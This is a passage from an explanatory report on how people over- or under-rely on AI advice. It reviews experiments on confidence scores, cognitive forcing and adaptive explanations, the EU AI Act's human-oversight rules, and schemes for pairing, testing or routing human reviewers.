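Without the labels, the best they could do is reject everything, at a cost of 80.

Inaccurate labels can eliminate this benefit. If the system labelled its weaker recommendations "85% sure", every recommendation would appear to have better than 5-to-1 odds of being right. Officers would accept all 100, including 20 wrong ones, at a cost of 100. If it labelled its stronger recommendations "80% sure", officers would reject all 100, and the cost would return to 80.

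Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people respond to inaccurate confidence in these two ways. In their first experiment, 126 people identified cities from photographs with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from advice |
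|---|---|---|
| **60% (too low)** | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| **70% (accurate)** | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| **80% (too high)** | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

People followed more wrong advice when the AI overstated its confidence, and rejected more right advice when it understated its confidence. Only 26% of those shown overstated confidence and 29% of those shown understated confidence noticed the problem. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among 184 people solving logic puzzles. Accurate confidence scores raised their accuracy by 20%, and inaccurate ones by only 2%.

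In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or accurate, and gave them feedback on its answers during practice. About three-quarters of those with an inaccurate AI now recognised the problem. People with the overconfident AI followed its wrong advice less often but rejected its right advice more often, and their overall results did not improve significantly. Many people seem to have lost faith in the AI altogether rather than adjusting its confidence scores up or down. Those with the underconfident AI also trusted its predictions less, although its answers were better than its scores suggested.

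An AI can also express doubt in words. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* reports that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." make people less likely to follow wrong answers, though the effect depends on the wording.

These averages don't show who benefits. A display helps only people whose decisions depend on it, so officers who always accept or always reject the system's recommendations would gain nothing, however accurate the scores were. An officer with good independent judgement would also gain less than the example suggests, because she would already suspect some of the recommendations the system labels as doubtful.

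### Deciding before seeing the advice

Other safeguards make people think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of these "cognitive forcing" designs on 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace. In one design, people made their own choice first and could revise it after seeing the AI's advice. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked. The researchers compared these with two designs that showed the advice and an explanation immediately, one of which also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure.

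The AI was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time with the simple designs and 48% with the forcing designs. But people found the right ingredient about equally often overall (56% and 57%), so those using the forcing designs must have done worse when the AI was right.

Buçinca and colleagues did not report that loss separately, but it can be estimated. If *s* is the overall success rate and *w* is the success rate when the AI was wrong, the success rate when it was right is

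(s − 0.25w) / 0.75.

The table applies this formula to everyone, and to people with high and low "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking.

| | Wrong advice followed, simple designs | Wrong advice followed, forcing designs | Success when AI was right, simple designs | Success when AI was right, forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone** | 64% | 48% | 72% | 67% |
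| **High need for cognition** | 77% | 57% | 85% | 81% |
| **Low need for cognition** | 50% | 37% | 57% | 50% |

The forcing designs therefore seem to have reduced over-reliance but also made people miss some good advice. The estimated losses are small enough to be due to chance, but they suggest that people who dislike effortful thinking missed at least as much good advice as those who enjoy it.

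Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing designs mainly benefit people with a high need for cognition, and warn that they could widen the gap between these people and those with a low need. The fall in over-reliance supports this less than it seems to, because although it was statistically significant only in the high group, both groups followed about a quarter less wrong advice than before. Better evidence comes from the full task, in which people also had to choose the best replacement ingredient. When the AI was wrong, the high group's success rose from 2% to 11%, and the low group's from 3% to 6%.

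People with a low need for cognition were no better at spotting the AI's mistakes, although they also seem less prone to over-reliance in the table. With the simple designs, both groups found the right ingredient less than 10% of the time when the AI was wrong. Those with a low need for cognition more often chose a different wrong ingredient, which doesn't count as following the AI.

Forcing designs may suit experts poorly, since experts are often reluctant to change their minds. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises studies in which experts who decided first made less use of AI advice, even when the AI was more accurate than they were. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared deciding first with seeing the AI's advice first, among 19 veterinary radiologists who checked dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Those who had to decide first changed only 5%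 of the diagnoses on which the AI disagreed with them.

On findings that radiologists tend to agree about, those who decided before seeing the AI's assessment were right 94% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 96% for those who saw it immediately. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 66% and 62%. The AI was right 94% of the time across all findings. If the same rate held for these findings, deciding first would lose about 1.9 correct diagnoses per 100 and gain about 0.2. These differences are small for a study of 19 people, but they illustrate how a safeguard against over-reliance can lose more correct diagnoses than it gains when the AI is usually right.

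The order mattered less for critical findings, where mistakes would be most dangerous. When the AI flagged a non-critical finding, radiologists who were immediately shown its assessment agreed with it 76% of the time, compared with 65% for those who decided first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Experts may already examine critical cases carefully enough that forcing them to decide first adds little.

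Showing advice only on request carries a different risk, because people who distrust the AI as much as Ben does would never ask. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between their three forcing designs, but their 15-minute experiment could not have detected a problem that develops over months.

### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation of a safeguard should report over-reliance and under-reliance separately, with and without the safeguard, for each type of user it might affect differently. Bo and colleagues' results show why both rates are needed. Highlighting uncertain words led to less over-reliance than the disclaimer did, but people who saw the highlighting also rejected far more correct advice.

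Researchers should decide which types of people to compare before they see the results, because if they try enough ways of dividing people, one will look important by chance. Wolczynski and colleagues measured self-rated expertise before the experiment and balanced it between the conditions. Researchers could classify people more directly by first giving everyone right and wrong advice without any safeguard and measuring how much of each they accept. To allow for luck in those first scores, they would need a comparison group with similar scores that never received the safeguard.

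Such comparisons require large samples. If two types of user are equally common, the margin of error for the difference between their responses is twice the margin for the average response. Detecting a 10-point difference between the types therefore takes four times as many people as detecting a 10-point average effect. An experiment just large enough to show that a warning works will usually be too small to show which type of user it works for.

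Evaluations should also report how much individuals differ, after allowing for chance, because researchers may not know in advance which types of people matter. In the example of the warning that only doubters heed, the standard deviation of the officers' acceptance rates rises from 18 points to 29.5. The bank would see the split growing even if nobody had thought to separate trusting officers from wary ones. But measuring this variation requires many decisions per person. Wolczynski and colleagues measured acceptance on only two decisions each, which was enough to compare experts with everyone else but not to show how much the experts differed from one another.

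## What do laws and organisations assume about the human reviewer?

Lawmakers rely on human reviewers more often than on disclaimers or confidence scores. They allow an AI system to recommend a decision about someone's loan, bail or benefits, provided that a person can check the recommendation and overrule it. How much protection this gives depends on the reviewer, and the rules focus far more on reviewers who accept too many recommendations than on those who reject too many.

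### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the company that supplies an AI system (the "provider") and the organisation that uses it (the "deployer"). Its strictest rules for permitted systems cover "high-risk" ones, including many used in education, asylum and criminal justice.

Article 14 requires providers to enable the people overseeing these systems to understand what the system can and cannot do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. This description follows the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, current to 27 July 2026.

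Article 14 does not mention the opposite error, distrusting output that is correct. The duties to understand the system and interpret it correctly offer some indirect protection, since overseers who do both should make fewer errors of either kind. But Article 14 also tells providers to let overseers disregard output "in any particular situation", without requiring a good reason. A loan officer could use this power to dismiss every recommendation without opening the file.

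Lawmakers had some reason to worry more about over-reliance. Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from using the system, and a loan officer who ignores good advice often leaves applicants no worse off than before the bank bought the system. But rejecting good advice can still harm the people the Act protects. An applicant loses a loan when the officer refuses it despite the system's correct recommendation to approve, and a cancer may go untreated if a doctor dismisses a correct warning.

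Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, although overseers are probably prone to others. They believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found little in its legislative history to explain the choice.

They also argue that the duty falls on the wrong party. Only the provider has to enable awareness of over-reliance, but over-reliance happens in the deployer's offices, and its causes include the reviewer's motivation and how the organisation works. This matters more when reviewers err in opposite directions. A provider can write one notice about automation bias for all its customers, but only the bank can discover that one officer accepts 98% of recommendations and another accepts 62%. The second officer doesn't need the notice, and it could make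 him reject even more good advice, as happened when the Estonian students were given a text about ChatGPT's limits.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but they can decide how to organise it. The sceptical officer could meet all these conditions, with a deep knowledge of lending, the bank's training and full authority to overrule the system, and still reject 38% of its correct recommendations.

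In 2026, lawmakers weakened Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which concerns AI literacy. The law firm Osborne Clarke compares the old and new texts in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they have to take measures to support its development, and need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives as reasons that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and that it burdened smaller companies.

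Both versions of Article 4 require organisations to take account of their staff's knowledge, experience, education and training. This is the closest the three articles come to recognising that reviewers differ, but the requirement covers what staff know, not whether they tend to trust AI too much or too little. The training experiments also suggest that a course can change how much people rely on AI without making them better at judging it.

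| | Who must act | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Article 4** | Providers and deployers | Support for staff's AI literacy | Since February 2025, in its weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| **Article 14** | Providers | A system that people can oversee, and awareness of automation bias | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| **Article 26** | Deployers | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

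Articles 14 and 26 apply from the earlier date to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as those in education or asylum, and from the later date to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The technical standards that will give Article 14 much of its practical meaning are unfinished, so there is still time to add more about under-reliance. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have published only one standard for high-risk systems,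 on quality management. Laux and Ruschemeier want future standards to refer to current research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. Such standards could also have companies measure how often reviewers reject correct output.

Enforcement would remain difficult. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain, showing that a reviewer over-relied on a system requires knowing what the right decision was, and for many decisions nobody knows. The same difficulty applies to under-reliance. Article 26 requires deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, but a borrower may take years to default. A bank that kept only the minimum would have deleted the recommendation before it could find out whether the officer had been right to follow it. (Banks have separate record-keeping rules, which may require them to keep the logs longer.)

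### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

Many other laws depend on a human reviewer. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world, of which 23 were proposed or enacted laws. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. When Green wrote, Canada required federal agencies using high-risk systems to have a human make the final decision, and Washington State required "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions made using facial recognition.

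Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, according to most research on how people use algorithms, people cannot reliably do what the policies require. Second, if reviewers cannot catch the algorithm's mistakes, requiring a reviewer makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable without making it safer. Agencies and vendors can then blame its mistakes on the junior official who approved them.

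Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify in writing why it wants to use an algorithm, and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency could start using the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. Green calls this institutional oversight, as opposed to a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm produces its output.

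Lawmakers could respond by stopping organisations from using a reviewer to escape regulation. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human does not change whether a system counts as high-risk, and human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems. This removes one way to avoid the AI Act, but it doesn't answer Green's first point, because a high-risk system with an ineffective reviewer still has no effective check. The GDPR's restriction also still depends on whether a decision was "solely" automated, and it is unclear what an officer who approves 98% of recommendations unread adds to the process.

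Another reply is that people may want a human reviewer for reasons besides accuracy, such as having an official consider their circumstances or having someone answer for the decision. Green accepts that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics or context. A reviewer could therefore be worth having even if he made decisions slightly less accurate. But this defence doesn't apply to the officer who accepts everything or the one who rejects everything, because neither reads the file.

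Public approval could also go wrong, because voters who trust AI too much might approve a bad algorithm and voters who distrust it by reflex might block a good one. Green's requirement for evidence reduces this risk if people pay attention to the evidence.

Green's first point is about people in general, and reviewers who err in opposite directions complicate it. Some reviewers, such as the advanced radiology residents, can do the job, but others cannot. An agency that reports only an average acceptance rate hides this difference, and if the rate matches its algorithm's accuracy, the agency may present it as proof that oversight works.

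Regulators checking for "meaningful" review could also be misled if they treat disagreement with the system as a sign of independent judgement. An official who accepts 62% of recommendations regardless of quality would look much more independent than one who accepts 98%, but because the system is usually right, most of the extra overrides are mistakes.

Differences between reviewers also undermine a main reason for using algorithms in government. As Green describes, officials such as judges and social workers have to apply the same rules to everyone while responding to individual circumstances, and governments adopt algorithms partly to make these officials' decisions more consistent. If one judge almost always follows a risk score and another often ignores it, similar defendants with the same score can get different outcomes.

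### Judges and public officials

Courts provide some of the best evidence on whether human reviewers improve on an algorithm, because many judges see the same kind of risk score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. Most would have made better decisions by following the score than by overriding it, but a minority improved on it, seemingly because they knew something the score didn't reflect. A rule that treated all overrides as valuable would therefore be wrong about most of these judges, though banning overrides would waste the skill of the rest.

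It is hard to tell which judges override the algorithm well. If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm considers safe, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Researchers have to estimate this from similar people whom other judges released. A court manager who only counted overrides would learn almost nothing about their quality.

A single official can also trust an algorithm readily in some cases and doubt it in others. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, whose work Laux and Ruschemeier cite, examined "selective adherence", in which officials follow an algorithm's advice when it matches their stereotypes about the person. Suppose an officer accepts 98% of recommendations to refuse applicants from one neighbourhood and 62% of those for another. If he sees equal numbers from each, he accepts 80% overall. His manager would have to compare his rates for the two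 neighbourhoods to find the problem, because comparing his overall rate with his colleagues' would not reveal it.

### Would a second reviewer help?

An organisation that distrusts its reviewers can require two of them to agree. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires this for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by their face. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum authorities if they consider the rule disproportionate.

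Suppose the bank adopts the same rule, so that a recommendation takes effect only if two officers accept it. The officers work independently, and the system is still right 80% of the time. Each accepting officer accepts 98% of recommendations and each wary officer accepts 62%, whether the recommendations are right or wrong. Two accepting officers therefore both accept a wrong recommendation 96% of the time (0.98 × 0.98), and two wary officers do so 38% of the time (0.62 × 0.62). The discerning officers, as before, each accept 95% of right recommendations and 20% of wrong ones.

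| | Right advice that passes | Wrong advice that passes | Errors per 100 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two accepting officers** | 96% | 96% | 22.4 |
| **One accepting, one wary** | 61% | 61% | 43.5 |
| **Two wary officers** | 38% | 38% | 56.9 |
| **Two discerning officers** | 90% | 4% | 8.6 |

An applicant's outcome depends heavily on which officers the bank assigns. If the bank pairs officers at random from a large staff that is half accepting and half wary, 64% of recommendations will pass on average, the same as if every officer accepted 80% of them.

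A second officer who cannot tell right advice from wrong only makes the pair more reluctant to accept advice. That helps if accepting wrong advice does more than four times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the same threshold as for one officer. This is a reasonable assumption for facial recognition, where a false match could lead to the arrest of an innocent person. It is less reasonable for a system that flags possible tumours. If two doctors had to agree before anyone acted on a warning, either of them could dismiss a correct one.

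Even two discerning officers make slightly more errors per 100 recommendations than one would alone (8.6, compared with 8). They let through less than one wrong recommendation instead of four, but block nearly eight right ones instead of four. The figure for wrong recommendations is optimistic, because a misleading file is likely to mislead both officers. If the same 20% of wrong recommendations fooled both, the second officer would catch nothing that the first had missed.

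A pair with one trusting and one wary officer passes 61% of recommendations, almost exactly what the wary officer would pass alone. One officer's trust does not balance the other's doubt, because both must accept a recommendation and so the more reluctant officer decides. If the bank required only one acceptance, the trusting officer would decide instead and 99% would pass.

The bank could send the cases a pair disagrees about to a discerning third officer. A mixed pair disagrees on about 38% of recommendations, and the third officer's review reduces the total to 15.8 errors per 100. This is a large improvement, but the pair contributes nothing to it. Neither officer can judge the advice, so the cases they disagree about are no more likely to contain mistakes than any others. If the bank removed the pair, sent the third officer the same number of cases at random and accepted the rest unread,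 it would make 15.4 errors per 100. Pairing helps only when at least one of the two officers can tell right advice from wrong.

### Testing the reviewers

A bank therefore needs to know which of its officers have good judgement. It could find out by adding test files with known answers to their normal work, without telling officers which files were tests. The recommendations would be right in some test files and wrong in others.

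The bank could identify extreme cases with relatively few test files. An officer who accepts 98% of recommendations regardless of quality has a 98% chance of accepting at least nine out of ten wrong test recommendations, while one who accepts 62% has a 6% chance. The bank would also need to include files with correct recommendations, because otherwise an officer who rejected everything would get the highest score.

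Old loans would make good test files because the bank knows whether customers repaid them. It wouldn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so the tests would mostly contain people whom someone had once judged acceptable. The bank should also vary the applicants' backgrounds while keeping their finances the same, which would expose an officer who follows advice selectively.

Such tests take time. Twenty files a year is a small burden for an officer who handles 1,000, but it is only enough to distinguish officers with very different habits. Detecting smaller differences would take far more files, as it does in experiments.

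Secret tests are also a form of surveillance, and staff may reasonably fear that managers will use the scores to discipline or dismiss them. The European Commission's text of Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work, but this duty does not cover tests of the people who oversee the system. The bank could tell officers that some files will be tests and show each officer their own results. At first, it could also limit its use of the results to deciding who reviews which cases. Even that would affect careers if the more difficult cases led to promotion.

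Officers may also try to beat the test. If test files look different, for example because they contain old dates, officers can study those carefully and approve the rest unread. If the bank judges officers on only one type of error, they can reduce it by making more of the other. Scoring them on a weighted total of both errors removes that incentive, but the bank must then state how much worse it considers one error than the other.

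### Choosing which cases people see

An organisation can choose which cases people review instead of choosing the reviewers. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) developed a method for deciding which cases to give to people and tested it on online participants who judged whether statements were true.

For each statement, the AI gave a probability *x* that it was true. These probabilities were calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the statements with *x* = 0.7 were in fact true. If the AI decides alone, it picks the more likely answer and is right with probability

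max(*x*, 1 − *x*).

The researchers then measured *V*(*x*), the probability that a person who sees the AI's assessment, *x*, gives the right answer. To maximise accuracy, the AI should decide alone when *V*(*x*) is lower than max(*x*, 1 − *x*), and a person should decide when it is higher. Suppose the AI is 95% sure of an answer, but people who see that figure are right only 90% of the time. Involving a person then results in five fewer correct answers in every 100.

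In the experiment, people did worse than the AI when it was confident, but their input helped when it was unsure. The best policy was therefore to automate the confident cases and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's assessment. The researchers used their first set of results to predict the accuracy of five policies, then tested all five. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy.

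People under-relied on the AI mainly because they overrated their own evidence, not because they thought poorly of the AI. This fits Caplin and colleagues' finding that overconfident people lost more where the AI was right.

Once the AI had handled the cases it was confident about, hiding its assessment of the rest from reviewers made no detectable difference to accuracy. This could be valuable for an office with both credulous and sceptical reviewers. Reviewers who never see the AI's advice can't rely on it too much or too little, so differences in how much they trust AI no longer affect the outcome, though differences in skill still do.

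But *V*(*x*) is an average over people, and part of the analysis assumes that everyone combines their own evidence with the AI's in the same way. If reviewers differ, an average can lead to the wrong choice. For example, when the bank's system is 80% sure of its recommendations, a wary officer makes the right decision on 57% of them and a discerning officer on 92%. With equal numbers of each, the average is about 75%. The bank would automate these cases because that is below the system's 80%, but it would do much better to give them to the discerning officers. Estimating *V*(*x*) separately for each reviewer would show this, but it would take far more data, and the bank would again have to test its staff.

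Automating the confident cases also depends on the system's confidence being accurate. If the system were right on only 80% of the cases it rated 95% certain, 20 wrong decisions in every 100 would go through unreviewed instead of five. The bank could catch this by having officers check a random sample of automated decisions. Reviewers might also lose practice if they see fewer cases. Laux and Ruschemeier recount that the European Parliament raised a similar concern before the AI Act became law, warning that people who work alongside AI can miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills.

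The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with significant consequences, so it may not allow this policy. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also looked for the best policy when a person must decide every case. Showing people the AI's full assessment worked best, and clearly better than showing them nothing. A simpler signal with only three levels (likely false, uncertain or likely true) worked about as well. People still did worse than the AI on the cases where it was confident, so requiring a person to decide every case reduced accuracy.

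That drawback may grow as AI improves. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. When the researchers estimated the effect of replacing it with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best policy still gave people a substantial, though much smaller, share of the statements, but was barely more accurate than the AI alone. Fact-checking by online participants is very different from deciding on bail or a loan, where an expert may know things that are not in the file. If the same thing happens in those jobs, though, improving accuracy will become a weaker reason to require a reviewer, and lawmakers will have to rely more on other reasons, such as giving people someone who will listen to them and answer for the decision.

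## Can a system adjust to how much each user trusts it?

An organisation could keep the same reviewers and have its software adjust to how much each one trusts it. The bank's system might give a doubtful officer reasons to accept a recommendation and a trusting one reasons to hesitate. To do this, it needs an estimate of each officer's current trust, one threshold for too little trust and another for too much, and something different to display to officers below the first and above the second.

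Evening out trust between the two halves of the split group of loan officers would reduce errors only if it also made the officers better at telling right advice from wrong. If the software only moved both halves to an acceptance rate of exactly 80%, they would still average 32 errors per 100 recommendations, as many as before.

### Explanations that depend on trust

Srinivasan and Thomason tested the idea in *Adjust for Trust*, a 2026 conference paper. Laypeople with degrees answered two-choice school science questions, and medical doctors chose among four diagnoses for synthetic patients. On each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, gave a final answer and learned the correct one. They then rated how much they trusted the AI to help them, from 0 to 10.

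Working alone, laypeople were right 67% of the time and doctors 74%. The AI was simulated. One version had accurate confidence scores and was right 71% of the time. An overconfident version, which only laypeople saw, was right 64% of the time. Each condition had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors.

The researchers first measured how participants responded to the AI without any adjustment for trust, counting only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Doctors followed 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

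New participants then received explanations that depended on their last trust rating. When the rating was 4 or below, they saw a short argument for the AI's answer. When it was 9 or 10, they saw one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. The table compares them with participants at the same level of trust who saw no explanations. Each range covers the doctors and the two groups of laypeople.

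| | Error the explanation targeted | Both error rates added together | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supporting argument at low trust** | 13% to 31% lower | 9% to 38% lower | 10% to 19% higher |
| **Counter-argument at high trust** | 10% to 23% lower | 19% to 36% lower | 8% to 20% higher |

Using both supporting arguments and counter-arguments in the same session worked better than using either alone. Showing them on every problem worked less well. Constant supporting arguments made doctors less accurate, and constant counter-arguments left trusting users of the overconfident AI worse off than if they had seen no explanations.

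This is the best evidence that timing matters, but people in the adaptive conditions also saw fewer explanations. Perhaps they read each one more carefully because explanations were rare. The experiment didn't include a group that saw the same number of explanations at random moments, which would have settled the question.

In a test with laypeople and the accurate AI, Srinivasan and Thomason changed only the speed of the interaction. When trust was high, making people wait 10 seconds before their final answer reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. Part of the benefit of a counter-argument may therefore come from the time it takes to read. When trust was low, showing a message for 10 seconds that the AI was thinking did not help.

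### A trial with a language model

The last experiment replaced the simulation with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024, and 60 laypeople answered the science questions with its help. The model worked through each question ten times and recommended its most common answer. Half the participants saw only the answer and a confidence score. The others also saw one of the model's lines of reasoning for the recommendation when their trust was low, or one for the other answer when their trust was high.

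| | No adjustment | Adjusted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Right advice rejected at low trust** | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| **Wrong advice followed at high trust** | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| **Both error rates added together, at low or high trust** | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| **Correct final answers, at low or high trust** | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The third row indicates whether people judged the advice better or merely changed how much of it they accepted. If *H* is the share of right advice that people accept and *F* the share of wrong advice, the two error rates add up to

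F + (1 − H) = 1 − (H − F).

Someone who accepts advice regardless of its quality scores 100%, however much they accept. The fall from 83.5% to 68.2% means that the gap between *H* and *F* grew from 16.5 to 31.8 points. Moving people away from extreme trust can widen this gap a little without improving their judgement, but a rough calculation with signal detection theory puts that effect at about 4 points or less. Participants therefore seem to have become better at telling right advice from wrong.

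A counter-argument could appear only if at least one of the model's ten attempts had reached the other answer, so trusting users saw one mainly on questions where the model's answer was uncertain. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from adjusting to the question rather than to the person.

### Changing moods or different people?

In the experiment without adjustments, reported trust correlated with over-reliance at 0.50 to 0.78 and with under-reliance at −0.74 to −0.90. These correlations are large for psychology, partly because they were calculated from averages. Srinivasan and Thomason grouped the disagreements by trust rating, calculated the error rates at each rating, and correlated those rates with the ratings. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions, so a rating predicts any one decision much less well than it predicts the average error rate.

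They also pool all users together. Suppose one loan officer always rates his trust at 9 and follows most wrong advice, while another always rates hers at 3 and rejects most right advice. Trust would correlate strongly with both errors even though neither officer's trust ever changed. A system could then ask each user just once, but it would have to keep asking if the correlation came from each person's trust rising and falling. Comparing each rating with that person's own average, as *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* does, would separate changes in a person's trust from differences between people.

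Pooling also lets a few people dominate the results, since usually distrustful people contribute most of the low-trust moments. When the researchers averaged by person instead, they saw similar trends, but most conditions had fewer than ten people with enough decisions at low or high trust. The explanations can also change who is at low trust later in the session, so the people being compared may no longer be alike. Results for all disagreements avoid this last problem and also favoured the adjusted explanations, though the gains from counter-arguments were smaller.

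### Guessing trust without asking

Asking people to rate their trust seems to do no harm. Participants who did so were right 61.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those who didn't, and both groups relied on the AI about equally. But few people would rate a chatbot after every answer, so a practical system would probably have to estimate each user's trust without asking.

Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of guessing from the history of a session. One keeps a running score, τ, which it updates after each answer *t*:

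τₜ = r(2aₜ − 1) + (1 − r)τₜ₋₁.

Here *a* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *r* sets how much the latest answer counts. The score rises after right answers and falls after wrong ones. Two people who have seen the same answers always get the same score, so it can't reflect the difference between Ann, who starts out trusting the AI, and Ben, who starts out doubting it.

None of the five methods worked well. Their estimates correlated with reported trust at 0.25 to 0.51. None scored above 0.5 on F1, a measure that combines the share of low-trust moments a method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, where 1 is perfect. For example, if trust is low in 20 of every 100 moments, a method that scores 0.5 might raise 20 alarms, of which 10 are false, and miss 10 low-trust moments. A false alarm could give someone who already trusts the AI too much another reason to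 agree with it.

An ordinary chatbot has even less evidence of how much a user trusts it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that a conversation shows what users type next but little of their private beliefs or later decisions. Even a sincere rating can mislead. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from AI, although the label affected neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice. A system that adjusted to those ratings would start trying to persuade radiologists to trust it more when they already relied on its advice as much as on anyone else's.

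### Testing what people do with wrong advice

A system can measure users' reliance directly instead of their trust. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, again used the task of choosing medicines for imaginary aliens. They included test questions on which the AI's advice was deliberately wrong. In a first experiment with 147 people, answers to two easy test questions predicted with 92% accuracy whether a participant was in the half who over-relied most.

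That figure may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers classified people by how they behaved during the same ten minutes as the test questions. In the earlier experiments on this task, only about 70% of people stayed in the same half from one part of the session to the next.

In the second experiment, 526 people answered two test questions and then received one of four kinds of help. The policy for over-reliers showed advice when the AI was certain and hid it when the AI was uncertain. The policy for everyone else showed advice on every question, after the person's first answer if the question was easy and the AI was certain, and immediately otherwise. The table shows people's accuracy minus the AI's, in percentage points.

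| | Over-reliers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy for their own group** | +3 | +5 |
| **Policy for the other group** | −3 | +8 |
| **Advice always shown first** | −3 | +9 |
| **Help chosen at random** | −10 | +9 |

Over-reliers did significantly better with the policy designed for them than with any other. A wrong guess about their type lowered their results by 6 points, but they still did no worse than under the usual practice of always showing advice first. For everyone else, the differences were small enough to be due to chance, and the personalised policies brought no significant gain across all participants.

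The table also suggests a simpler approach, which is to hide uncertain advice from everyone. That would have put the whole group between 5 and 6 points above the AI, compared with 4 for personalisation, without having to classify users. Careful users did well (+8) with this policy, which was meant for over-reliers, and answered about 11 seconds faster per question than with their own. However, the AI in this experiment was uncertain exactly when its advice was wrong, and no real system's uncertainty matches its errors that closely.

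The policy designed for careful users may also have made some of them less careful. Those on it followed 41% of plainly wrong recommendations, compared with 18% for careful users who received random help. Swaroop and colleagues think that a varied mix of help teaches people to check the AI, and that these participants switched to steady advice before they had learned to do so. If so, a system that measures someone's reliance only once can soon make that measurement out of date by acting on it.

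### Policies that learn what helps

Other systems learn from data which kind of help produces the best decisions, without trying to measure trust at all. The one in Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, starts with no information about a new user. For each question *x* and each kind of help *A*, it estimates the chance *r* that this person will answer wrongly, based on their record with similar questions. It then chooses the help with the lowest

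r(x, A),

after an adjustment that favours kinds of help it has seldom tried. This adjustment could be useful for someone like Ben, who would now and then see the AI's advice even though he never asked for it.

The researchers tested the system on 80 people. In an image task, they blurred the evidence so that the best kind of help depended on the animal in the picture, and the better of two versions of the system beat every fixed policy. In the other task, people answered questions on four school and college subjects with a language model's help. Personalised help was no better on average than always showing the model's answers, because most people generally did better when they saw those answers. Personalising the help would probably add even less with a stronger model, at least where accuracy is the only goal.

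Srinivasan and Thomason object that this method assumes people will keep responding to each kind of help as they have so far, when a run of bad advice can change how they respond to the next piece.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used records from 142 people who had chosen exercise programmes for fictitious patients to derive policies for supporting each decision. The policies picked one of four options: a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, help on request, or no help. They took into account how uncertain the AI was, what the person knew, and how much the person enjoyed effortful thinking (their "need for cognition").

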